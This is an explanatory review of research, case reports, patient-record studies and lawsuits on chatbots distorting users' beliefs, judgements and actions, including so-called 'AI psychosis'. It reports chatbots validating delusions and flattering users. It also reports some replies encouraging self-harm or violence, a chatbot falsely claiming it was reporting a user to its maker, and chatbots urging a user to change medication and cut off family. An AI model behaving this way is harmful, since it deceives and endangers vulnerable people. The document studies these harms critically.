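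The reply to the woman with the grey car would probably be rated "moderate", since it resembles the example of the neighbour and the television. The rules are more lenient about comfort. In one example, a person who has just discovered a partner's affair asks three anxious questions about themselves in one evening, such as whether they were stupid not to notice, and the chatbot reassures them each time. The rules rate this "none" because brief reassurance in a crisis is appropriate. They rate a conversation "severe" if the person asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person.

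### How Claude rated its own conversations

To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first discarded those with little relevance, such as requests for computer code, leaving 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated these on all seven scales and summarised the behaviour it found. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group. The phrases that Sharma and colleagues attribute to users come from these descriptions and are illustrative, so they may not be anyone's exact words.

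To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched these exactly 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because on a four-level scale a program that rated everything as mild would be within one level of every human rating except the severe ones.

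Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure rare false alarms, which can greatly inflate the count of something rare. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to only one harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent. The first filter instead leads to undercounting. In a separate test, it threw out about 12 per cent of the conversations in which Opus would have found a moderate or severe potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn against treating their figures as precise.

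### How common the distortions are

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the severe rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential was much more common, found in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type of distortion.

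Rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with roughly 5 per cent of those about health and under 1 per cent of those about software. Software came up in around 40 per cent of all conversations, which lowers the overall average. That average therefore probably understates the risk for someone who mainly asks Claude about their marriage.

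Sharma and colleagues apply these rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. Severe potential for distorted beliefs would appear in 76,000 of them (100 million × 0.00076), and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. Anthropic puts the rate of severe authority projection at 1 in 3,900 conversations, which by the same arithmetic would be about 26,000 a day.

These are numbers of conversations, and the number of people could be very different. If users averaged ten conversations a week and every severe conversation came from a different person, 0.76 per cent of users would have one each week. If a small group had several every day, the share would be far lower. The calculation also assumes that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users, which Sharma and colleagues do not expect to be true.

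OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimates that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 per cent show possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with about 800 million weekly users at the time, this meant roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The same shares of the 1.2 billion users that OpenAI reported in September 2026 would be 840,000 and 1.8 million, but the shares may well have changed since.

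The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused these problems. Any population of this size includes people who are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them would use ChatGPT even if it had no effect on their condition. The attachment figure is the most relevant of the three to over-trust, because OpenAI's definition includes attachment at the expense of real relationships, but it doesn't measure how many of those people trust the chatbot over their own judgement.

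The accuracy of the estimates is hard to judge. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and compares its system to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones. But its announcement gives neither the full detection rules nor the rate of false alarms, so outsiders can't apply its method to other records. Sharma and colleagues did publish their rating instructions, which other companies could apply to their own records.

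### Signs of actual harm

When a conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion, Sharma and colleagues also used Opus to check for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user who reports acting on a false belief or regrets sending a message that the chatbot wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would amount to 48,000 and 18,000 conversations a day.

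In the first group, people appeared to have adopted theories about surveillance, fraud or being stalked by people who were supposedly dead. Some had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most still believed the theory. In the second group, people had sent partners and relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them on, and often regretted it at once. They felt the words were not theirs, or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

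Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the chatbot. But Opus could also find harm where there was none, because it had to judge whether a belief was false from the same one-sided account that Claude had received. If a woman leaves her husband after Claude calls him abusive, the transcript may not show whether he was. The researchers also tested this part of the system less thoroughly, adjusting its instructions until the results matched their own judgement on a few examples.

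They found no sign of actual distortion in value judgements. This is weak evidence that none occurred, since the method relies on people noticing the change and mentioning it in the same conversation. If the man who lost his jobs came to accept a chatbot's idea of what makes a life successful, he would probably regard it as his own opinion and not mention any change.

### Placing the chatbot's judgement above one's own

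Authority projection was the rarest of the four amplifying factors. The definition covers only users who explicitly place the chatbot above themselves. Somebody who asks for help with 20 decisions and follows every answer does not qualify unless they also say something like "you know better than me", though they may get a high rating for distorted actions instead. The woman with the grey car would not count if she silently accepted the reply over her own doubts, so there is probably more deference than this measure captures.

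Sharma and colleagues examined 539 conversations with moderate or severe authority projection, about 1 in 2,800 of the sample. Most often, users treated Claude as an expert or mentor, used titles such as "Sensei", and asked it to direct their career or love life. Others addressed it as an owner or master, a god, a parent or a husband. Some asked permission to eat or sleep. In one of the milder groups, users promised to carry out whatever Claude decided, though they sometimes pushed back.

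The second most common pattern among the 539 was the reverse of authority projection, in which users made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues attribute their inclusion to classification errors. The descriptions also mention creative role play and pet play, in which a person can write abject submission without meaning it. Role play may explain why severe authority projection was about twice as common as moderate in Anthropic's figures. On every other scale, severe ratings were the rarest.

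Authority projection was rare, but it and attachment had the strongest links with signs of actual harm. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, the share with signs of actual distortion rose steadily with the severity of authority projection. One would expect this if deference makes people more likely to act on bad advice.

The link between deference and harm doesn't establish that deference caused the harm. People who defer to a chatbot tend to report back for further instructions, so their conversations contain more evidence of what they did. Opus also rated both deference and harm from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could have raised both ratings. The link is still a good reason for developers to watch for deferential language.

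### Verdicts on other people and on oneself

In 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements, the most common subject of judgement was somebody in the user's life. Other common subjects were whether the user had behaved rightly and whether a relationship could last. The user's worth came up less often, but often enough for Sharma and colleagues to call it a meaningful category.

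In a typical verdict, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" based on one side of the story. In a group of conversations about work, Claude called colleagues vultures and cowards, while users asked whether they were being too paranoid. Some of these users then resigned or cut off contact. The man who described a quarrel with his wife is therefore more typical than the man who asked whether he was a failure.

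The rating rules split judgements of a person's worth between two categories. Telling someone they are kind or selfish counts as a value judgement, but telling them they are clever counts as a factual claim. The self-worth figure would therefore leave out a musician who asks whether they are talented, as well as people whom Claude confirmed as prophets or as geniuses who had solved famous problems in physics. In the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, the potential distortion often concerned the user's identity and abilities, though it more often concerned what other people were thinking or feeling.

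Claude seldom invented facts in these conversations. It most often distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought. The second most common way was giving precise answers to questions that nobody could answer, such as the percentage chance that a man was in love with the user. Most conversations about beliefs escalated, with each confirmation supporting a larger claim. Conversations about value judgements usually did not escalate, as people kept asking for much the same verdict. In one group, Claude often told users that they were seeking reassurance compulsively, and many agreed and then asked again.

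Anthropic concludes that users asked for these verdicts and willingly gave up their own judgement, rather than being passively manipulated. The descriptions support this conclusion, though it is convenient for the company. Anthropic also accepts that Claude went along with such requests when it could have directed people back to their own values, and that reducing sycophancy would not be enough to solve the problem.

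### Ratings from the people affected

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down, which sends the whole text to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same scales to more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For each of the three distortions, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

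Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually been affected. This is partly by definition, since regret was one of the signs. The figure for value judgements is especially doubtful because the researchers found no clear example to test that part of the system on.

Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Being misled feels much like learning something, so a company can't rely on complaints to find these cases. The ratings apply to whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users.

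The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the topics where the risk was already highest, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. Either Claude or the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people have a reason to complain about them, so personal conversations make up more of the rated ones.

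Sharma and colleagues then tested whether training would reward such replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to produce a bad reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. A reward model, a program that scores answers during training, then picked the best from larger and larger sets of these replies. Developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

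Choosing replies more selectively made little difference to the share that took over the user's judgement. The reward model neither favoured these replies, as users' ratings would suggest, nor filtered them out. The average could hide opposite effects on different prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found for agreement with mistakes. Opus also graded inconsistently, sometimes classifying identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best", which would make little difference to someone determined to obey.

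### Inside 19 delusional spirals

Random samples contain few of the worst cases, and Claude's records covered single conversations, so they could not be used to follow one person over months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the chat histories of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families connected with a chatbot. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. The histories contain 391,562 messages, nearly a third of them from one person's exchanges with a chatbot, which averaged about 200 messages a day for 19 months.

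Some of the stories began with ordinary tasks. One person was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot played. Another discussed physics, came to believe they had found a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. A third became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, while the chatbot compared them to geniuses. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

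Moore and colleagues defined 28 kinds of message and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label every message. They report that the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user, or to what the two were discussing, in 37.5 per cent of its messages. It told one user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbot often rephrased what the user had said, extended it a little, and then said it was unique and had enormous implications.

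That percentage is probably too high. When three of the researchers checked 13 messages that Gemini had labelled this way, the majority agreed with only four of the labels. If that rate held for all the labelled messages, the real share would be about 12 per cent. Thirteen messages are too few for a reliable correction, and the researchers often disagreed with one another about this label. Even at 12 per cent, someone who exchanged 100 messages a day with the chatbot would read about six such statements.

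Other labels were more reliable. Gemini labelled 21.2 per cent of the chatbot's messages as implying that the chatbot was sentient, and the researchers agreed with 13 of the 14 such labels they checked. Gemini labelled 65 per cent of the messages as affirming or encouraging the user, and the researchers agreed with 15 of the 18 they checked.

After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as they did after other messages at a similar point. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both express affection and talk for longer.

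The replies to people in crisis were inconsistent. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and two researchers checked each one by hand. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and it encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9 per cent. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence after messages about violence towards others: 33.3 per cent in one place and 17 per cent in another. Both figures depend on a label that the researchers confirmed in only 3 of 10 checks, and only two participants sent more than four violent messages. The figures are evidence that such replies occurred, but not of how often a chatbot would give them to other people.

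These findings don't show how common delusional spirals are. Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been harmed and left out histories with no evidence of delusion, so the histories that remained were bound to contain it. They also had no ordinary users for comparison, and a chatbot might call those users' ideas profound just as often. GPT-4o, which is now old, accounted for 81 per cent of the messages whose model could be identified, but the researchers also found flattery and delusional content in conversations with GPT-5.

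The same histories offer some evidence on whether the chatbot led or followed. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, by many of the same researchers, reports that the chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6 per cent of their messages and the users in 15.3 per cent of theirs. The researchers built two statistical models to predict which message would endorse a delusion next. In the first, earlier messages from either side could influence the other, while in the second only users could influence the chatbot. The first model predicted the messages much better, which is hard to explain if the chatbot merely echoed people whose delusions would have developed in the same way without it.

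A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two more turns it exceeded the user's effect on the chatbot.

The paper notes that this does not prove cause. Something outside the chat, such as several nights without sleep or an encouraging friend, could have affected what users wrote and when. An experiment could settle the matter, but it would mean deliberately feeding people's delusions, which the researchers rule out as unethical. Their records also lack official diagnoses and contain little about the participants' lives before they began talking to a chatbot.

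## Clinical records and personal accounts

A psychiatrist can learn things about a patient that a chat history leaves out, such as whether the person has been ill before and what their family noticed. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and later asked it about deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently backed these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, and doctors found no drug use or physical disease. Seven months after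 leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

A case report like this can establish that something happened and in what order. It can't show how often it happens, because nobody writes up the students who use ChatGPT for eight weeks and stay well. It also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Many people have their first manic episode in their twenties, and mania makes people talk and write more, so some of this man's heavy use may have been an early symptom. Østergaard reasonably concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, but a single patient can support it only weakly.

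The evidence is somewhat stronger when symptoms disappear and then return along with the suspected cause, as when a rash clears up and reappears with the next dose of a drug. PsyPost describes a woman who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She recovered with treatment, but three months later she had resumed long conversations with the chatbot and the belief returned. But she had also lost sleep while travelling and had restarted medication for attention deficit disorder, and both can contribute to psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, another case report, the doctors judged that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

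Case reports can also serve as early warnings. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* gives the example of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Those defects had been so rare that a few cases close together were strong evidence. First episodes of psychosis are much more common. Jongsma and colleagues' *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (2019) pooled studies from many countries and found about 27 new cases a year per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 320,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would have a first episode each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and many of them would have been talking to it in the weeks before.

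### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

Allan Brooks, a divorced father of three from Cobourg, Ontario, had used ChatGPT for years and thought of it as a better search engine. In *Man vs. Machine*, Milton (2026) dates the start of his delusion to 6 May 2025, when Brooks was on the couch with his eight-year-old son. A question about pi led to a discussion of Brooks's own mathematical ideas, which ChatGPT treated as important.

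DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reprints a New York Times analysis of the transcript, so this case is unusually well documented. Brooks came to see the chatbot as a lab partner and companion. Five days in, he named it Lawrence, after the British butler his friends joked he would have when he got rich. The chatbot told him that his framework, in which numbers emerge over time rather than being fixed, could have valuable uses. Brooks had lost his recruiting business during his divorce, so he had reason to hope this was true.

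Futurism reports that Brooks asked ChatGPT for an honest opinion more than 50 times, and that when he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, it replied "Not even remotely crazy". Brooks was right to question such a surprising claim, but he asked the same system that had made it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that language models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier reply, and ChatGPT had already praised the idea at length.

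The claims then grew, and Brooks came to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger and that everything depended on what he did next. Fortune (2025) reports that the conversation took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. Over three weeks, that is about 14 hours a day, which left him little time to talk to anyone who might have disagreed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who analysed the transcript, found that ChatGPT had also falsely told Brooks it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI.

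Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped end the episode. It had written none of the earlier conversation, and when Brooks described his discovery, it replied that the discovery was almost certainly not real. A mathematician would have been a better judge, but Gemini was available immediately. Brooks then confronted ChatGPT, which finally acknowledged that he was right to doubt the discovery. According to Michigan Public (2026), the experience left him deeply shaken. He is now in therapy and says he had no mental health problems before.

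In The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, Brooks also recalls that ChatGPT explained its behaviour by comparing itself to a rocket ship with no return button and saying that its first priority was to keep him engaged. A language model has no special access to its maker's intentions, so this explanation is not reliable evidence of them. By then Brooks was angry and expected an accusation to be true, so ChatGPT may have been agreeing with him again.

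### Eugene Torres and the false reality

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, also first used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, in his case spreadsheets and legal advice, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. In May 2025 he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that people live in a computer-generated world, as in *The Matrix*.

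ChatGPT seemed to confirm the simulation theory. It told Torres that he was one of the "Breakers", or "souls seeded into false systems to wake them from within", according to Ha (2025), in *Spiraling with ChatGPT*. This answer made a claim about reality and gave him an important role in it, so doubting the theory would also have meant giving up that role. The theory was also hard to refute by observation, since a convincing simulation would look exactly like the real world.

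Ha also reports that Torres changed the drugs he was taking and cut off his family and friends after ChatGPT encouraged him to. He lost contact with the people most likely to contradict him. Changing medication can also disturb sleep and thinking, so it is hard to separate the effects of ChatGPT's claims about reality from those of its medical advice.

Many users would recognise Torres's reason for trusting ChatGPT. According to a New York Times passage quoted by Gruber (2025), he thought of it as a search engine that knew more than any human could, and didn't know that it tended to flatter. He had seen it do well with spreadsheets, but that was no evidence that it could tell whether the world was real.

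When Torres eventually became suspicious and challenged ChatGPT, he got the reply that it had lied to him and manipulated him. But when the New York Times published his story, he was still using ChatGPT, and believed that it was sentient and that he had to stop OpenAI from removing its morality. Unlike Brooks, who had checked with a source outside the conversation, Torres took the correction from the chatbot that had misled him.

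Gruber objects to the article's opening claim that ChatGPT distorted Torres's sense of reality. He accepts that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but sees "zero evidence" that it caused them. He is right that the conversation alone can't settle this, though Torres and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality. ChatGPT's influence on what Torres did next may call for less caution than its role in starting the delusion. Even if he already suspected that the world was false, he might never have cut off his family without encouragement.

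Other people's delusions have ended, or at least been challenged, in different ways. A man whom Michigan Public calls James thought he had to rescue his chatbot until he read about Brooks and recognised his own story. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer who went to a beach for a date with another writer, who never came. Because the promise specified a time and place, its failure was visible.

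### Searches of patient records

Researchers can avoid relying on the most dramatic stories by searching the records of everyone a health service has treated. Østergaard's group did this for all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. It searched more than 10 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers independently read each note and judged whether chatbot use had potentially contributed to the patient's symptoms, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

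They judged that it had for 38 patients, or about 1 in 1,400. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, and others had problems such as eating disorders or mania. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help their mental health, such as for company or to understand their symptoms, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

"Potentially contributed" is a loose criterion, and it included cases in which the chatbot was only the subject of a delusion. But the search must also have missed a great deal, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Only 1 patient in 430 had a note that mentioned one, although ChatGPT was already popular. In Aarhus University's *New research: AI chatbots may worsen mental illness*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. He may well be right, but the notes are not enough to estimate how many more there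 are. He also accepts that staff have become more aware of chatbots, which probably explains part of the rise in such notes over time.

Bergson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describe a larger American search that covered only psychosis. They searched records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT", then discarded records that were unrelated to AI or in which the primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters read the notes of the remaining 73 patients and classified 28 as having "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis linked to their use of a chatbot. Another 17 had used AI with no apparent effect on their illness, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot.

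According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the centre gave mental health care to 215,712 people during the study, so the 28 cases are 0.013 per cent of patients, or about 1 in 7,700. The Danish figure for delusions alone is about 1 in 4,900, which is fairly close given how different the two studies' methods were. Neither figure measures the risk to chatbot users, because both totals include many patients who never used one. Counting only the 45 Vanderbilt patients with documented use would give 62 per cent, but this overstates the risk because clinicians are more likely to write about a chatbot when it seems to be part of the problem.

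Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61 per cent) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29 per cent of those who had delusions about AI but no documented use. Among patients whose use seemed neutral, the share was 17.6 per cent (3 of 17), according to Lee's *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026). Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot will supply answers at any hour. Clinicians may also take a fuller history when somebody first falls ill, which would make them more likely to record chatbot use. The comparison groups are also very small.

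The researchers also point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. But that period covers 23 of the roughly 40 months studied, so about 16 cases would fall in it if they were spread evenly. More people were also using chatbots by then, and more clinicians had heard of the problem, so the timing is weak evidence against GPT-4o. The study also covers only one medical centre and uses a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

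Hospital notes rarely include patients' conversations with chatbots. The review *The Parallel Consultation* observes that some patients tell their doctors they use a chatbot but not what they have said to it. Researchers in San Francisco and at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat histories with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison could show whether symptoms in the notes came before or after the chatbot began to endorse a belief.

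### Support groups, public complaints and lawsuits

Many people who believe a chatbot harmed them never appear in psychiatric records. Etienne Brisson, a former business coach from Quebec, founded the Human Line Project after one of his relatives became deluded. The Logic reported in 2026 that the project had helped 357 people since March 2025, up from an earlier count of just over 240. Daily Sabah reports that most members of the project's support group had used ChatGPT, but that cases involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, had recently increased.

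These counts show that the problem extends beyond a few famous cases, but not how common it is. Staff and volunteers look for stories on Reddit and other forums and send questionnaires to the people affected or their relatives, as The Logic describes, so the total depends partly on how hard they look. Some of the same people may also appear in the group's count, the press coverage and the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues. The group referred 12 of the 19 people in that study, and Brooks now runs some of the group's support meetings.

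News reports are even more selective. In one collection of media cases, more than half of those with a clearly described severity were deaths, and psychiatric hospitalisation was the next most common outcome. Such figures reflect what gets reported (Stuff, 2026). Chung and colleagues (2026) call for formal safety monitoring to find out whether the harms reported in the media match the risks clinicians can verify.

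Milder complaints are easier to find online. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 people from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. About 2.56 per cent of the discussion concerned delusions, and about 1.4 per cent concerned addiction. The researchers searched for posts using 73 words related to sycophancy and estimated how common each theme was from word lists, so these percentages are not rates of harm among users. Some accounts were second-hand, such as one about a friend with existing mental health problems who declared another friend a prophet.

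One of the least dramatic posts may be the most relevant to ordinary users. Its writer had a conflict with a colleague, and ChatGPT validated every suspicion and praised the writer's bravery. The writer later realised that they had been reading too much into things and could have started a quarrel over something they had imagined. No hospital would record this, but it is probably closer to the danger facing the woman with the grey car than anything that happened to Torres.

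Lawsuits contain more serious accounts, which remain allegations unless a court establishes them. In November 2025, Brooks and six other plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California. They claim that conversations with ChatGPT caused delusional behaviour and led to mental health crises, according to The Logic. Brooks was still waiting for news of his case when The Hustle interviewed him in 2026. By September 2026, a man from California had also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his religious delusions during a manic episode (Prada, 2026, *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus*).

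Other lawsuits concern deaths. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) mentions a 2024 case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and a 2025 case against OpenAI, each over the death of a teenager. A suit reported in March 2026 blames Gemini for a man's death. In British Columbia, the mother of a Tumbler Ridge shooting victim alleges that ChatGPT gave the attacker information and assistance. Her claim mainly concerns dangerous help, which a chatbot could give even to someone who did not trust its judgement.

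Lawyers write complaints to win cases, so they quote the most damaging passages from conversations that may run to thousands of pages. A trial would let the company present the rest, and courts can order it to hand over records that researchers can't obtain. The lawsuits may therefore produce better evidence than the complaints contain.

### What "AI psychosis" means

No diagnostic manual lists "AI psychosis". Journalists and some psychiatrists use the term for several things, which makes it hard to say how common it is. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, expected a wave of patients when he first read about it, but he says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that it never came. The Vanderbilt clinicians, by contrast, began their study because they had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. Both impressions could be accurate, since 28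 cases in 40 months is fewer than one a month at a centre that treated more than 200,000 people.

Torous and two colleagues proposed asking what role the chatbot played. Bergson and colleagues used the same four roles to classify their cases.

| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Vanderbilt cases |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis | 3 |
| Amplifier | Makes existing symptoms worse | 18 |
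| Co-author | Helps develop a story that encourages risky actions | 1 |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | 6 |

The chatbot's role in an illness affects what treatment can achieve. Torous imagines someone developing schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness, because the chatbot is only the object of the delusion. His second hypothetical patient is managing an illness well until an imaginary romance with a chatbot keeps them awake night after night. In that case the chatbot is an amplifier, and using it less might help a lot.

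The boundaries are less clear in practice. Torous describes amplification as occurring in people with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. But 18 of the 28 patients were amplifier cases and 17 were first episodes, so at least 7 were both. The Vanderbilt raters therefore seem to have used the word more broadly, perhaps to include people whose first symptoms began shortly before the chatbot made them worse. If so, choosing between "catalyst" and "amplifier" depends on dating the first symptom, which can be very hard when suspicion develops gradually.

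People have long had delusions that the radio or television was speaking to them, and Torous says no one would reasonably claim that these devices cause psychosis. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI without any documented use fit this pattern, since AI seems to have been only the subject of their delusions. The comparison with radio and television is weaker for people who talk to a chatbot for weeks. Torous can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, but a chatbot does talk to its user and may agree with the delusion. The 19 chat histories also suggest that the chatbots influenced users' delusions as well as featuring in them.

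In May 2026, Nielsen and Osler argued against the terms "AI psychosis" and "AI-induced psychosis". They object that "AI psychosis" groups illnesses by content, which can be the same in very different illnesses. A conviction that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and each may need different treatment. They also doubt that the phenomenon is new, and borrow the phrase "old wine in new bottles" from psychiatrists who studied delusions about technology in 2003. As early as 1810, a patient, James Tilly Matthews, believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him.

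They object to "AI-induced" because it implies a single cause, and compare it to "job loss psychosis", which would reduce a complicated illness to one event. This is a good reason to avoid the label, but a chatbot can still contribute to a breakdown, just as losing a job can. They also suggest that if chatbots could induce psychosis in healthy people, clinics would probably see far more cases. That is evidence against a large effect, but not a small one. If chatbots added 1 per cent to the 320,000 first episodes expected among ChatGPT's users each year, about 3,200 more people would fall ill, and few clinics would notice any change.

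Nielsen and Osler worry that the term could lead people to treat odd beliefs or a romantic attachment to a chatbot as illness, and that fear of the label could stop users from confiding in a friend or doctor. They acknowledge that the term is also politically useful, because a striking name draws attention to companies' design choices.

Nielsen and Osler think the debate has paid too much attention to false beliefs. They propose the term "existential drift" for a gradual change in a person's sense of what is real and ordinary. Other people normally keep that sense in check by seeing the same things from a different viewpoint and disagreeing, whereas a chatbot has no independent view of the world but can feel like company. The woman with the grey car might never become certain that anyone was watching her, yet slowly come to find the chatbot's account of her street more real than her neighbours'.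 Nielsen and Osler would not necessarily call this psychosis, and a search of hospital records would miss it. Their argument is philosophical, and testing it would require a way to measure the change before the person holds any belief a doctor would call a delusion.

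## Trials of warnings and user education

People whose problems with a chatbot lead them to a psychiatrist have often been talking to it for weeks. A warning or lesson has to work earlier, while the user is still deciding how much to believe. Researchers have tested quite a few of these measures, mostly in a single session and often by asking people how much they trust the chatbot. But lower trust only helps if it falls more for wrong answers than for right ones.

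### Less trust or better judgement

Puppart and Aru (2025) ran a small trial, reported in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, that measured how often students accepted wrong suggestions from ChatGPT and how often they rejected right ones. Of 36 Estonian students in their last year of school, 17 read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT, and the other 19 also read how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then tackled eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students who rejected a right suggestion could not get the puzzle right, because the researchers had removed the right answer from the remaining options.

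The first two columns of figures below come from the trial or follow from its results. The third describes a hypothetical lesson that improves discrimination, the ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

| | Brief text | Full text | Invented lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed | 80.9% | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Wrong suggestions followed | 55.9% | 48.7% | 30.0% |
| Difference between the two | 25.0 points | 14.5 points | 50.9 points |
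| Good decisions per 100 if half the suggestions are right | 62.5 | 57.2 | 75.4 |
| Good decisions per 100 if 90 per cent are right | 77.2 | 62.0 | 79.8 |

Students who read the full text followed less advice, both right and wrong. Only the drop for right advice was statistically significant, so they ended up worse at telling right advice from wrong. The last row assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate chatbot. If so, general distrust does more harm as chatbots improve, because there are more right answers to reject.

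The estimates are rough because only 36 students took part, and the full text took only about four minutes to read. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier trials with simulated AI advisers in which short texts did reduce reliance on wrong advice. In one of them, a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

### Standing disclaimers

The simplest safeguard is a sentence on the screen saying that the chatbot can be wrong. In *AI talking science* (Journal of Science Communication, 2026), Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 German adults a finished conversation between a user and a chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first read a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found the information, and their existing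 attitude to chatbots mattered far more.

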